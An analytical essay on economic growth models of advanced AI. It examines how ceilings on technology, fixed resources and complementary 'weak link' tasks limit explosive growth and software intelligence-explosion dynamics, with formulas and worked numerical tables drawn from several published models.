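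Ȧ/A = s·A/(1+β)

The growth rate of technology is proportional to its level, which is the simplest case of hyperbolic growth, φ = 1. Steeper diminishing returns lower the slope and delay the singularity but can't prevent it. With s at 20 percent, A at 0.4 and β at 3, the formula gives growth of 2 percent a year, about the usual rate in rich countries, and a singularity in 50 years.

### The best idea

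All of these results assume that A can rise for ever. In his 2021 Oxford lecture on the subject, Jones attached a proviso to the infinite incomes: there have to be infinitely many ideas to discover. The paper that came out of the lecture, published the following year, considers what happens if there are not. Suppose that there is a best idea, with productivity Ā. Technology then reaches Ā in finite time and stays there. If machines do all the work, output becomes

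Y = Ā · K

This is the "AK" model of growth theory, in which capital has no diminishing returns because the machines need nobody to operate them. Capital grows by s·Ā·K − δ·K a year, so output grows at the constant rate

s·Ā − δ

and it does so for ever. Jones compares the outcome to science fiction: machines invent everything that can be invented, then spread through the universe, rearranging matter and energy into more of themselves.

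The height of the ceiling has little effect on when technology stops improving, but here it sets the permanent growth rate. With the same numbers as before (s of 20 percent, δ of 5 percent, A starting at 0.4), output grows 11 percent a year with a headroom of 2, 35 percent with a headroom of 5, and 75 percent with a headroom of 10. Growth passes 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth, at a headroom of about 4.4. A fairly low ceiling on technology can therefore still allow explosive growth in output, provided that machines can do all the work. Growth also stays near its highest level after technology reaches the ceiling, because capital grows fastest when A is highest and A remains at its maximum permanently.

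The saving rate could change as returns rise, which would change the growth rate. People might save more because investment pays so well, or less because they expect to be rich anyway. According to Trammell and Korinek, under the usual assumptions about how people spread consumption over time, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if technology keeps improving at a steady rate. If technology has a ceiling, the permanent growth rate is less certain than the formula makes it look, because it depends on s, the share of income people choose to save when capital pays a return nobody has seen.

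Jones's result also depends on machines taking over the production of goods, not only research. If production still needs people, capital's exponent is one third, and the population is constant, output per person rises for a while and then stops. A headroom of 5 would eventually raise it by a factor of 5^(1.5), or about 11, which is a very large gain by historical standards. Nearly all of that gain would come within a century of the technology's arrival.

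### Something nobody can make more of

Human labour acts here as a fixed factor, and land, energy or matter would act in the same way. Jones gives an illustration in another context. Some bacteria can double their numbers every twenty minutes as long as they have nutrients, and at that rate a colony would outweigh the Earth within two days. Self-replicating machines at the technological ceiling are in the bacteria's position, and so are their nutrients. If Z is the amount of the fixed factor, output is

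Y = Ā · K^a · Z^(1−a)

Each further machine now has less land or energy to work with and adds less to output. Wear and tear, however, takes the same fraction of the stock as before. The two balance when s·Y = δ·K, and capital stops growing at

K* = Z · (s·Ā/δ)^(1/(1−a))

Output levels off with it. With technology stuck and Z fixed, nothing in the equation can restart it.

In these models, growth can continue for centuries after technology stops improving. If the fixed factor earns 5 percent of income, so that a is 0.95, and technology has just stopped at a headroom of 5, output at first grows about 33 percent a year. The rate is still 16 percent after fifty years, 10 percent after a century, 5 percent after two centuries and 1.6 percent after five centuries. Output multiplies some fifty million times in the first century. This is hardly a limit in any physical sense, and the result mostly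 reflects the formula's generous assumption that capital can keep replacing land and energy at the same rate, however little of them each machine has left.

Trammell and Korinek are also uneasy about that assumption over the long run. They note that energy is hard to replace with other inputs in the short run but easier over longer periods, which suggests to them that resources have stayed cheap only because people kept inventing ways to use less of them. If capital can't replace the resource, output becomes proportional to the amount of the resource multiplied by the efficiency with which the economy uses it. If that efficiency also has a ceiling, so does output.

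The table shows the four combinations, assuming that machines do all the research, capital and the fixed factor are the only inputs to production, and the exponents stay constant.

| | No fixed factor: Y = A·K | Fixed factor: Y = A·K^a·Z^(1−a) |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling on technology | Output reaches infinity on a finite date | The same if 1/(1−a) exceeds β; otherwise growth slows towards zero, but output passes every level |
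| Ceiling at Ā | Output grows for ever at s·Ā − δ | Output levels off |

With a constant exponent, only the combination of a ceiling and a fixed factor guarantees that output levels off. A fixed factor alone may not prevent the singularity. If resources earn 5 percent of income, 1/(1−a) is 20, far above a β of 3, so the feedback loop still produces a singularity. Resources' share would have to rise to a third of income before the feedback became too weak to produce one. For this reason, Trammell and Korinek expect that automating both production and research in the near future would bring a substantial period of accelerating growth before resources slowed it, even if resources are hard to replace.

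### How long the headroom lasts

With a ceiling on technology, all future annual growth rates of A sum to the natural logarithm of the headroom, ln(Ā/A0). Faster growth only uses up this fixed total sooner. The table gives the number of years until technology reaches the ceiling at a constant, continuously compounded growth rate.

| Headroom | At 2% a year | At 10% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
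| 10 | 115 | 23 | 8 |
| 100 | 230 | 46 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 345 | 69 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 138 | 46 |

(With 30 percent compounded once a year instead, a thousandfold headroom lasts 26 years.)

If technology can improve a thousandfold before reaching its limit, that headroom would last about 350 years at the pace of the past century and a half, and economists would have no practical reason to think about the limit. At 30 percent growth a year, it could run out in about 25 years. The time depends on the logarithm of the headroom, so a large error in the estimated headroom produces a much smaller error in the time. Raising the headroom from a thousandfold to a millionfold only doubles the time.

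This arithmetic applies to forecasts that contain no ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the idea production function with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, and calculates that a decade of fast-growing AI research effort would raise technology to about 50 times its starting level, more than 300 years' worth of progress at the normal pace. If the headroom is 1,000, that decade uses up 57 percent of the remaining proportional growth, and if the headroom is 50, it uses up all of it. Such a forecast therefore implicitly assumes that the ceiling is at least that high, and evidence for this assumption has to come from outside the research equation. Physical limits provide some, though only for particular processes.

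### A hyperbola with a ceiling

Constant growth up to a wall is a crude picture. A smoother one takes the hyperbola, whose growth rate is proportional to A, and multiplies it by the logistic brake:

Ȧ/A = 0.02 · A · (1 − A/Ā), starting from A = 1

Growth is fastest when technology is halfway to the ceiling, at A = Ā/2, where the rate is 0.02·Ā/4. Technology can therefore grow 30 percent a year only if Ā is at least 60.

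The time to the peak comes from integrating the equation:

t_peak = 50 · (1 − 2/Ā + ln(Ā − 1)/Ā)

| Headroom | Fastest growth of technology | Year of fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% a year | 51 |
| 60 | 30% a year | 52 |
| 100 | 50% a year | 51 |
| 1,000 | 500% a year | 50 |

The ceiling has almost no effect on when growth peaks but a very large effect on the peak rate. In all four economies, growth starts at a little under 2 percent a year and peaks at about the time technology would have become infinite without a ceiling. The peak rate is proportional to the headroom. With a headroom of 10, technology grows at most 5 percent a year, which is faster than any rich country has sustained but not explosive. With a headroom of 1,000, it briefly grows 500 percent a year.

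The fast phase is also short. With a headroom of 100, technology grows faster than 30 percent a year for only about 3.6 years. The duration is almost the same with a headroom of 1,000, because the extra room makes growth faster instead of prolonging it. At a steady 30 percent a year, technology would take 23 years to grow a thousandfold.

Several of these numbers depend on the form of the equation, and there is no evidence for this brake. If technology grows freely until it reaches the ceiling and then stops, its growth rate reaches 0.02·Ā, so 30 percent growth requires a headroom of only 15 and arrives after about 47 years. If the brake is 1 − (A/Ā)², which stays weak for longer, the required headroom is 39. The required headroom depends far more on the feedback than on the brake. If growth rises with the square root of A instead of with A itself, technology needs a headroom of about 1,500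 to reach 30 percent growth, which takes about 97 years.

Whether technology reaches the ceiling also depends on the functional form. In Jones's model, the economy reaches the best idea on a definite date. On the smooth path, A only approaches Ā, but with a headroom of 60 the remaining gap halves about every seven months, so the difference matters little in practice. The result for the logarithm of the headroom holds for every path that ends at the ceiling, as does the constant growth of the AK economy once A has settled.

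### Do infinite predictions discredit the models?

One objection to all explosive models is that they must be wrong because they predict infinite output, which an economy cannot produce from finite resources. The economist Robert Solow objected that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually, and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas".

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) quotes the remark and replies that scientific theories commonly hold within limits and fail outside them. Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light but is still accurate for much slower objects, such as cannonballs. Davidson adds that the growth loop must eventually fail because of physical limits, but that this doesn't imply it will fail soon. Some models, such as Example 1, also produce explosive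 growth without reaching infinity.

Trammell and Korinek took the same view in an earlier version of their survey. They wrote that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. An economy could follow such a path only until land, energy or some other factor that has not been a serious constraint lately becomes one. This applies to the AK economy too. Growth of 35 percent a year multiplies output by more than 10^15 in a century, so Jones's "for ever", like a singularity, can hold only until such a constraint binds.

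The reply is good, but it leaves out how far the valid range extends. Physicists know where Newton's mechanics starts to fail, but nobody knows the headroom, and growth in the bounded hyperbola depends heavily on it. With a headroom of 1,000, a model with no ceiling would work well until roughly the last year before the peak. With a headroom of 10, growth would never become explosive, and the model would be misleading long before the explosion it predicted. So the objection fails against the claim that growth could accelerate a great deal, but has some force against any particular claim about how much.

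Davidson accepts that total factor productivity will reach an absolute maximum, but gives two reasons why this does little to rule out explosive growth. First, if machines do every task, output still grows at the AK rate, which "could be very high indeed". Second, technology may be far below the maximum, which leaves room for growth to accelerate on the way. The first reason is sound if nothing essential is in fixed supply. Elsewhere in the report, though, Davidson expects the economy eventually to use its fixed physical resources in the best possible way, after which output stops growing. These two outcomes, continued growth and an end to growth, are the two lower cells of the table above. The second reason is a judgment about how far technology can still improve, and it is weaker if one essential task that cannot improve is enough to limit total output.

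Davidson estimated about a 30 percent probability of explosive growth by 2100, and a less than even chance that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30 percent a year even with AI able to replace workers. Possible bottlenecks included regulation, mining and transport, slow physical experiments and fundamental limits on technology. On the other side, Davidson noted that China's economy grew 9.5 percent a year for four decades and that microbe populations grow far faster than 30 percent a year. Davidson acknowledged spending very little time on the bottleneck question, so that estimate is tentative.

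### Ceilings and brakes in recent models

Most recent models of AI and growth have no maximum technology level. An exception is *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI investment and automation from the research institute Epoch AI. Its basic equations let hardware and software efficiency improve without end, which the paper calls a major shortcoming. *GATE* therefore adds a parameter to each equation that reduces the growth rate of efficiency as it nears a maximum. The paper bases the hardware maximum on physical limits and the software maximum on the fact that many standard algorithms are already optimal, meaning that no algorithm for the same problem can scale better. These maximums apply only to computing, not to technology in the whole economy.

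Other models slow the loop in different ways. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), knowledge that generates more knowledge on its own reaches infinity at a critical date. The paper then adds a burden of sorting good ideas from bad, which grows as ideas multiply. This prevents the explosion if the burden grows faster than ideas arrive; otherwise, knowledge still reaches infinity in finite time. An easier way of checking ideas would reduce this friction, but it would not raise a true ceiling on technology.

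Trammell and Korinek describe two constraints that could slow technological progress. First, some experiments have to follow one another, so there may be a maximum rate at which technology can improve, however many human or AI researchers are at work. If that rate were 10 percent a year and the best possible technology were a thousand times better than today's, reaching it would take at least 69 years. Better machines might raise the maximum rate, but Trammell and Korinek regard how much as a matter for speculation. Second, an inventor profits only until someone invents something better. If inventions came ever faster, the profitable period would shrink to nothing, so firms would stop investing well before technology reached its upper bound.

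## When only some tasks have a ceiling

In the models so far, one number, A, represents all technology, so a ceiling on A limits everything. But technologies differ in how far they can improve. Aghion and colleagues compare Colossus, a British code-breaking machine of 1943 that made 500,000 calculations a second, with a Chinese supercomputer that reached 9 × 10^16 in 2016, a roughly 10^11-fold increase. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits their further gains. An economy that needs both calculations and electricity can reach a ceiling even if most of its technologies have none.

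### Tasks that complement one another

To describe such an economy, economists split production into tasks and give each its own technology level:

Y = [ Σ w_i · (A_i·X_i)^(−(1−σ)/σ) ]^(−σ/(1−σ))

X_i is the labour or machinery used for task i, A_i is the technology level in that task, and w_i is the task's weight. The weights sum to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task's relative price falls by 1 percent, the economy uses σ percent more of it relative to other tasks. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and total spending on a task falls as it gets cheaper.

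The production functions with constant exponents in the earlier models have an elasticity σ of exactly 1, and in those models machines can set off a singularity while people still do part of the work. Aghion and colleagues point out that this is no longer true when σ is below 1, because scarce labour holds growth back unless machines do every task.

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors with slow growth, including many services, take up a growing share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. An essential task that is hard to improve is a weak link, because it limits total output however much the other tasks improve.

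### An example with an elasticity of 0.5

With σ = 0.5 the formula becomes simple:

Y = 1 / Σ( w_i / (A_i·X_i) )

Average speed on a journey follows the same rule. Even if a car covers half the distance instantly, its average speed only doubles, because the other half takes as long as before.

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks with ten workers on each, and five of the tasks become infinitely productive. Their terms in the sum drop to zero. If the workers on the other five tasks stay where they are, the sum halves and output doubles. But the fifty workers on the infinitely productive tasks are no longer needed there. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those has twenty workers instead of ten and produces twice as much, so output reaches four times its original level. If nine of the ten tasks become infinitely productive, output rises tenfold if no workers move and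 a hundredfold if they all move to the last task.

If a share f of tasks becomes infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of (1−f)^(−σ/(1−σ)) when inputs stay where they are, and by (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)) when inputs move to the other tasks.

| Elasticity σ | Half the tasks, inputs stay | Half the tasks, inputs move | 90% of tasks, inputs stay | 90% of tasks, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 18 |
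| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 1,024 | 10^9 | 10^10 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Every gain is finite while σ is below 1, but it could be 20 percent or ten billionfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies the moving-inputs formula to research, where it gives the most that laboratories could produce with unlimited computing power if people still had to do some tasks.

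Tasks with a ceiling may still have some room to improve. A power plant that turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity could become at most 2.5 times as efficient even if it wasted nothing, and the true maximum is lower because of Carnot's theorem. If half of all tasks could improve 2.5-fold and the other half had no limit, then with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the whole economy could improve at most 5-fold if inputs stayed in their current tasks and 10-fold if they moved between tasks.

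### The natural-laws objection

Aghion and colleagues use this reasoning against the idea that a superintelligent AI must bring about a singularity in output. They let the AI improve itself along a hyperbola, so that productivity at cognitive tasks becomes infinite on a finite date. What happens next depends on physical tasks. If a smarter AI speeds up invention there without limit, physical productivity explodes too, and output with it. But natural laws may impose a limit instead:

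max(A_physical) = c

where c is a constant that no amount of intelligence can raise. Physical tasks are essential, so output per unit of input then stays finite. This holds even if machines do every task, which separates the objection from the more familiar doubt about whether AI can do everything people do. Aghion and colleagues present computing as a warning: arithmetic became 10^11 times faster, and economic growth did not accelerate.

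The reasoning is sound, but the limit on output is looser than it looks, because the constant c limits what each machine can do but not the number of machines. Carnot's theorem, for example, limits a power plant's efficiency, but an economy can build a second plant. If machines can do all the remaining tasks cheaply, the result is AK growth, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge.

The gains in the table can be converted into growth rates using the numbers from the earlier examples (A starting at 0.4, a fifth of output reinvested, 5 percent of capital wearing out each year). If half the tasks become infinitely productive at an elasticity of 0.5 and the freed machines move to the remaining tasks, A rises fourfold to 1.6 and output grows 27 percent a year. If 90 percent of tasks do so under the same conditions, A rises to 40 and output grows nearly 800 percent a year. Natural laws of this kind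 rule out infinite output on a finite date, but they are compatible with explosive growth until a fixed factor runs short.

### A higher level or lasting growth

The outcome is different if people have to do the remaining tasks, since an economy cannot build more people. Suppose that half of all tasks improve by 10 percent a year for ever, that the rest never improve, and that inputs stay where they are. With an elasticity of 0.5, output follows

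Y(t) = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.1t))

The improving tasks get better by 10 percent a year throughout. At first they make up half the value of output, so output grows 5 percent a year. After ten years they make up 27 percent, and output grows 2.7 percent a year. Growth falls to 1.2 percent after twenty years and to below 0.1 percent after fifty, when output is just short of twice its original level.

This path is exactly the logistic curve with a headroom of 2. When the elasticity is 0.5, steady exponential progress in a share f of tasks and none in the rest always produces a logistic path for the whole economy, with a headroom of 1/(1−f). So the economy's output can follow a logistic curve even if no single technology slows down.

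If the remaining tasks improve too, output eventually grows at the rate they improve. Growth also lasts if the set of remaining tasks keeps shrinking. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. A fixed workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and output growth settles at that fraction divided by 1−σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year is enough for 2 percent growth. The share of tasks done by workers approaches zero, but they still earn about two thirds of all income. If automation stopped with 5 percent of tasks left, this source of growth would stop too.

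### How long weak links delay an acceleration

In *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), Jones gives weak links as the main reason to expect a slow transition. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Jones thinks automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

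The Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), in which the journal's managing editor summarises the essay, includes one of its illustrative calculations. AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. This matches the formula for inputs that stay put, with an elasticity of 0.2, so the calculation assumes that displaced workers do not move to other tasks. If they could move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 138 percent. Retraining software engineers as electricians takes time, so 19 percent may be a fair guess for the first few years, but it is too low for the long run.

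Jones adds that weak links may bring harm sooner than benefits, because damage to one link affects the whole chain. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, making 5 percent of tasks infinitely productive raises total output by 5 percent, but cutting those tasks to a tenth of their normal output lowers total output by 31 percent.

Jones and Tonetti build weak links into their simulated economy. They set σ at 0.3, in line with estimates for capital and labour, and β at 3. They first work out how much automation contributed to growth in American private business. By their estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and machines got better at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87 percent lower.

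They then simulate the future twice, with machines improving either as in private business or as in the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people is 9.5 points a year. A number Φ (phi, in capitals) measures how strongly growth feeds itself, and growth explodes if Φ exceeds 1. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (growth of people's own productivity + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial growth rate

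The automation rate is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Φ is lower when the elasticity is lower or when people improve more slowly.

In the private business version, Φ is 0.95. If the population grows 1 percent a year, the long-run growth rate is Φ × 1%/(1−Φ), or 19 percent, but the economy approaches it so slowly that income in 2060 is only 13 percent above the old trend. In the computer version, Φ is 2.06, but the explosion still takes about forty years because the tasks people still do hold output back until machines have taken over almost all of them.

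Both versions can also include a permanent weak link, a 3 percent share of tasks that machines never learn. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that might resist automation for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten classroom. In the private business version, the weak link makes no visible difference to income for 75 years. After that, growth falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve.

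The numbers are provisional. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, the gain in income by 2060 was 19 percent rather than 13. In the computer version, growth in 2040 was just under 10 percent in the March draft and 13 percent in slides that Jones presented in May. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines did in which year, and in the January draft they called this the key "weak link" in the results. If the true automation rate were half the estimate, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The conclusion that complementary tasks slow an acceleration is more secure than any particular date.

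### Whether the links stay weak

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to how seriously each side takes weak links.

One reply is that substitution gets easier with time, as Trammell and Korinek argue for energy. In the table, infinite productivity in 90 percent of tasks raises output 27-fold after inputs move if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, and ten billionfold if it is 0.9. A ceiling that high would still exist but would hardly matter in practice. Past estimates of the elasticity are well below 1, but they come from economies in which no task was close to free, so they are a weak guide to what people would do if most tasks were nearly free.

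Another reply is that AI will improve the physical tasks as well. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti, forecasts that robots will exceed human productivity at every task that growth requires by about 2030, and that the economy will grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The elasticity would then hardly matter for human labour, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy. Jones and Tonetti's model would produce similar growth if it used the same forecast about robots, so the disagreement is more about how fast machines take over tasks than about how production works.

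In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) run a simple simulation that fully automates software research but only 5 percent of research elsewhere, and it reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a reason it might spread. When tasks are complements, firms put more of their capital into the tasks where machines have the least data and perform worst. Machines then improve at those tasks and automation keeps expanding. In the long run this expansion outweighs the Baumol effect, and capital does all the work.

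These replies work against weak links that consist of human labour, though some of those links may survive. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical tasks that are bottlenecks, meaning that output cannot grow without bound unless the amount of the task does too, or an extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. If computing power is limited, people may keep such a task because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, they keep it only if the cost of automating it is infinite, which is a much stronger condition than being difficult for today's robots. Even complete automation would leave max(A_physical) = c in place, because it changes who does the task, not the physical limit on how well it can be done.

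Another reply is that new tasks may replace the capped ones. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which research can either automate existing tasks or create new ones. If both happen at the same pace, the automated share of tasks stays constant and growth is steady. Jones and Tonetti object that when tasks are complements, a new essential task is one more weak link and could easily reduce output. They prefer to model new procedures for old tasks, as when farmers tilled the soil first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

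On this view, the limit that matters for the economy is that of the best possible procedure for a task, including procedures that nobody has invented. An economy that has perfected its steam turbines can still get electricity from wind, although wind turbines have a maximum efficiency of their own. Carnot's theorem limits the efficiency of steam turbines, but it does not set the limit for electricity, let alone for the light, heat and motion that people want electricity for.

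## Models of AI improving AI when there is a limit

The economy-wide models treat AI research as one activity among many. A narrower group of models covers only the loop in which AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems. In these models, A measures either how efficiently AI systems use computing power or how capable they are. The ceiling is then a limit on software or on intelligence, and AI could reach it while most other technologies still had plenty of room to improve.

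### Efficiency as extra labour

Suppose that AI can already do research as well as a person, and let A be its efficiency, the amount of research work it gets from each unit of computing power. With computing power C, the amount of AI labour is

L = C·A

Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many virtual researchers. The idea production function, written for the yearly increase in A instead of its growth rate, is

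Ȧ = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where k is a constant. Replacing L with C·A gives

Ȧ = k · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Diminishing returns subtract β from the exponent, and the larger workforce adds λ. If λ is greater than β, efficiency grows hyperbolically even if the number of chips stays fixed. Ord points out that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same substitution decades ago, in the case of AI labour that makes chips faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use it in their 2026 paper on automating AI research.

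If β were about 3, as it is for the whole economy, the exponent would be far below 1. A software explosion therefore requires that ideas for better software get harder to find much more slowly than ideas in general.

The table shows how long software would take to reach a ceiling if its first doubling in efficiency took a year and nothing slowed its progress on the way.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Headroom of 1,000 | Headroom of a million | Headroom of a trillion |
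|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.76 times | 3.9 years | 4.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 0 | the same | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| −0.4 | 1.32 times | 46 years | 780 years | 200,000 years |

In the top row, raising the ceiling from a thousandfold to a trillionfold improvement delays reaching it by only three months. But about 30 doublings happen in those three months, which would take 30 years at the initial pace.

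The size of such an explosion therefore depends on how far software can improve, and the available estimates are guesses. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), one author interviewed people about how efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain and how large the gains might be, then had reviewers look over the results. To avoid a bias towards a low ceiling, the author included further fundamental improvements that a reviewer had pointed out. In a later online discussion, the same author described the limits as especially speculative and agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in the paper's Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn values. A wider range would put more probability on the most dramatic explosions, and also on small ones if it extended downwards.

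Even an accurate estimate of this ceiling would cover only part of the loop in which AI improves AI. Ord objects that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which researchers become more numerous but not more able, rather than an intelligence explosion. AI systems could also use their research to become smarter, and would presumably choose the best mix of efficiency and intelligence gains, so Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

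### When the loop also pays for its inputs

The software loop keeps computing power constant. The loop is stronger if AI labour also produces the income that pays for more chips, buildings and research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the condition for growth to explode in that case:

r + d > 1

Here r is λ/β, the return on research investment, and d is the returns to scale of all the inputs that the economy can accumulate by reinvesting its output. If d is 1, doubling these inputs doubles output without any new ideas. If d is 0.7, doubling them raises output by only 62 percent, because something else, such as land, stays fixed.

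This is the condition for Aghion and colleagues' Example 3 in another form, with d in place of a and r in place of α/β: each 1 percent rise in output leads to a further r + d percent. Erdil and Besiroglu prove that, when the sum is above 1, the growth rate of output rises at least in proportion to

Y^((r+d−1)/(1/β+d))

With β at 3, λ at 1 and d at 1, the exponent is 0.25, so growth becomes 19 percent faster whenever output doubles.

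American research data imply an r of about 0.32, so growth can explode with d as low as 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as strong support for explosive growth, since they don't need to assume that machines can replace every fixed input. They think there is about an even chance of explosive growth this century if AI can do most or all human work.

The weakness is that r is assumed to be constant. As technology approaches a ceiling, β rises without bound, so r falls to zero and r + d falls to d. If d is 1, explosive growth becomes the constant growth of an AK economy, and if d is below 1, growth fades. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that physical limits will eventually stop growth, but don't expect any to constrain it this century.

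A limit on software also puts a floor under the cost of an AI worker. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu freeze technology altogether and let the economy build AI workers as it builds machines. Output then grows at least 30 percent a year if an AI system that can replace one person costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. With a saving rate of 20 percent, the threshold is about $15,000. That was also their rough estimate of the cost, from 2023 chip prices and a guess at how much computing the human brain does. Software that merely matched the brain would therefore just reach the threshold. If efficiency could rise tenfold beyond that, growth would be about five times as fast, since in this model it varies with cost to the power −0.7.

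### When AI only helps human researchers

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, reach a much less dramatic conclusion with similar equations. In their main model there are two stocks of ideas, general technology G and AI algorithms M, and each makes research on the other more productive:

Ġ/G = (M·R1)^0.8 · G^(−3.1)

Ṁ/M = (G·R2)^0.8 · M^(−0.4)

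R1 and R2 are the numbers of human researchers in the two fields. The exponents −3.1 and −0.4 come from American data for the whole economy and for semiconductors. If the number of researchers grows 1 percent a year, general technology eventually grows at a steady 1.6 percent a year and AI algorithms at 5.2 percent.

The loop's strength is again the product of two effects. A 1 percent rise in M eventually raises G by 0.8/3.1, or 0.26 percent, and a 1 percent rise in G raises M by 0.8/0.4, or 2 percent. The product is 0.52, so each round is about half the size of the one before. Almeida and colleagues get explosive growth only in scenarios where existing ideas make new ones easier to find in at least one of the two fields. They conclude that an explosion would need "very specific and perhaps unlikely" parameter values.

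Their equations support a weaker conclusion. The product exceeds 1 when the exponent for AI algorithms falls below 0.21 in absolute value, even if ideas are still getting harder to find in both fields. Jones reports an estimate of 0.2 for computer chips, which would make the product 1.03. The threshold between steady and explosive growth lies between two published estimates for the chip industry, and neither describes research on AI software.

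The simulations show a burst of growth before the long run. When they start from an estimate of the present ratio between the two stocks, AI algorithms improve explosively for about ten years and then slow down. With other estimates of the exponents, the burst is smaller and lasts longer. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, Almeida and colleagues report long-run growth of −1.6 and −5.2 percent, but these figures can't be right as they stand, because research never destroys ideas in these equations. Growth would instead fade to zero, and technology would level off.

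The main difference from the software loop is that AI here makes human researchers more productive but never replaces them, so long-run growth follows the number of people doing research. Almeida and colleagues set aside AI that could do all human work as "science fiction". If AI did the research on its own algorithms, with the same exponents of 0.8 and 0.4, the result would be the top row of the earlier table. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether AI will replace human researchers than about how hard ideas are to find.

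### How fast is fast enough for a singularity

All these models use power laws, in which research output depends on A raised to some constant exponent. Ord asks which conclusions survive without that assumption. Let the yearly increase in A be any positive function of its level:

Ȧ = f(A)

Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the steps from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

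t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to infinity

If the sum is finite, A reaches infinity on that date; otherwise it never does, however fast it grows. The table shows the results of this test for four equations, each starting from A = 2, where log is the natural logarithm.

| Equation | Time to 1,000 | Time to a million | Time to 10^100 | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ȧ = A | 6.2 | 13.1 | 230 | never |
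| Ȧ = A·log(A) | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.8 | never |
| Ȧ = A·(log A)² | 1.298 | 1.370 | 1.438 | 1.443 |
| Ȧ = A² | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The second equation gives double exponential growth, which overtakes every exponential but has no singularity. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 produces a singularity. The power law can't represent double exponential growth, because exponents above 1 lead to a singularity and all others lead to exponential growth or less.

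Ord suggests that A·log(A) could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". It is still a narrow case, and the equation would no longer hold if the researchers duplicated even a small amount of work.

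A ceiling makes the distinction less important. If A can't exceed a million, it reaches that limit in 3.0 units of time under the second equation and 1.37 under the third, and it stays finite under both.

### The time round the loop

In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back into further improvement immediately. In practice, an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics.

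There can be no singularity if the generation time is constant, or if it shrinks but never falls below some minimum. Only a finite number of generations fits into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Adding A² at each step produces a double exponential, whereas the same equation in continuous time would produce a hyperbola.

Ord proves that a singularity requires two things. Generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and A must grow without bound over those generations.

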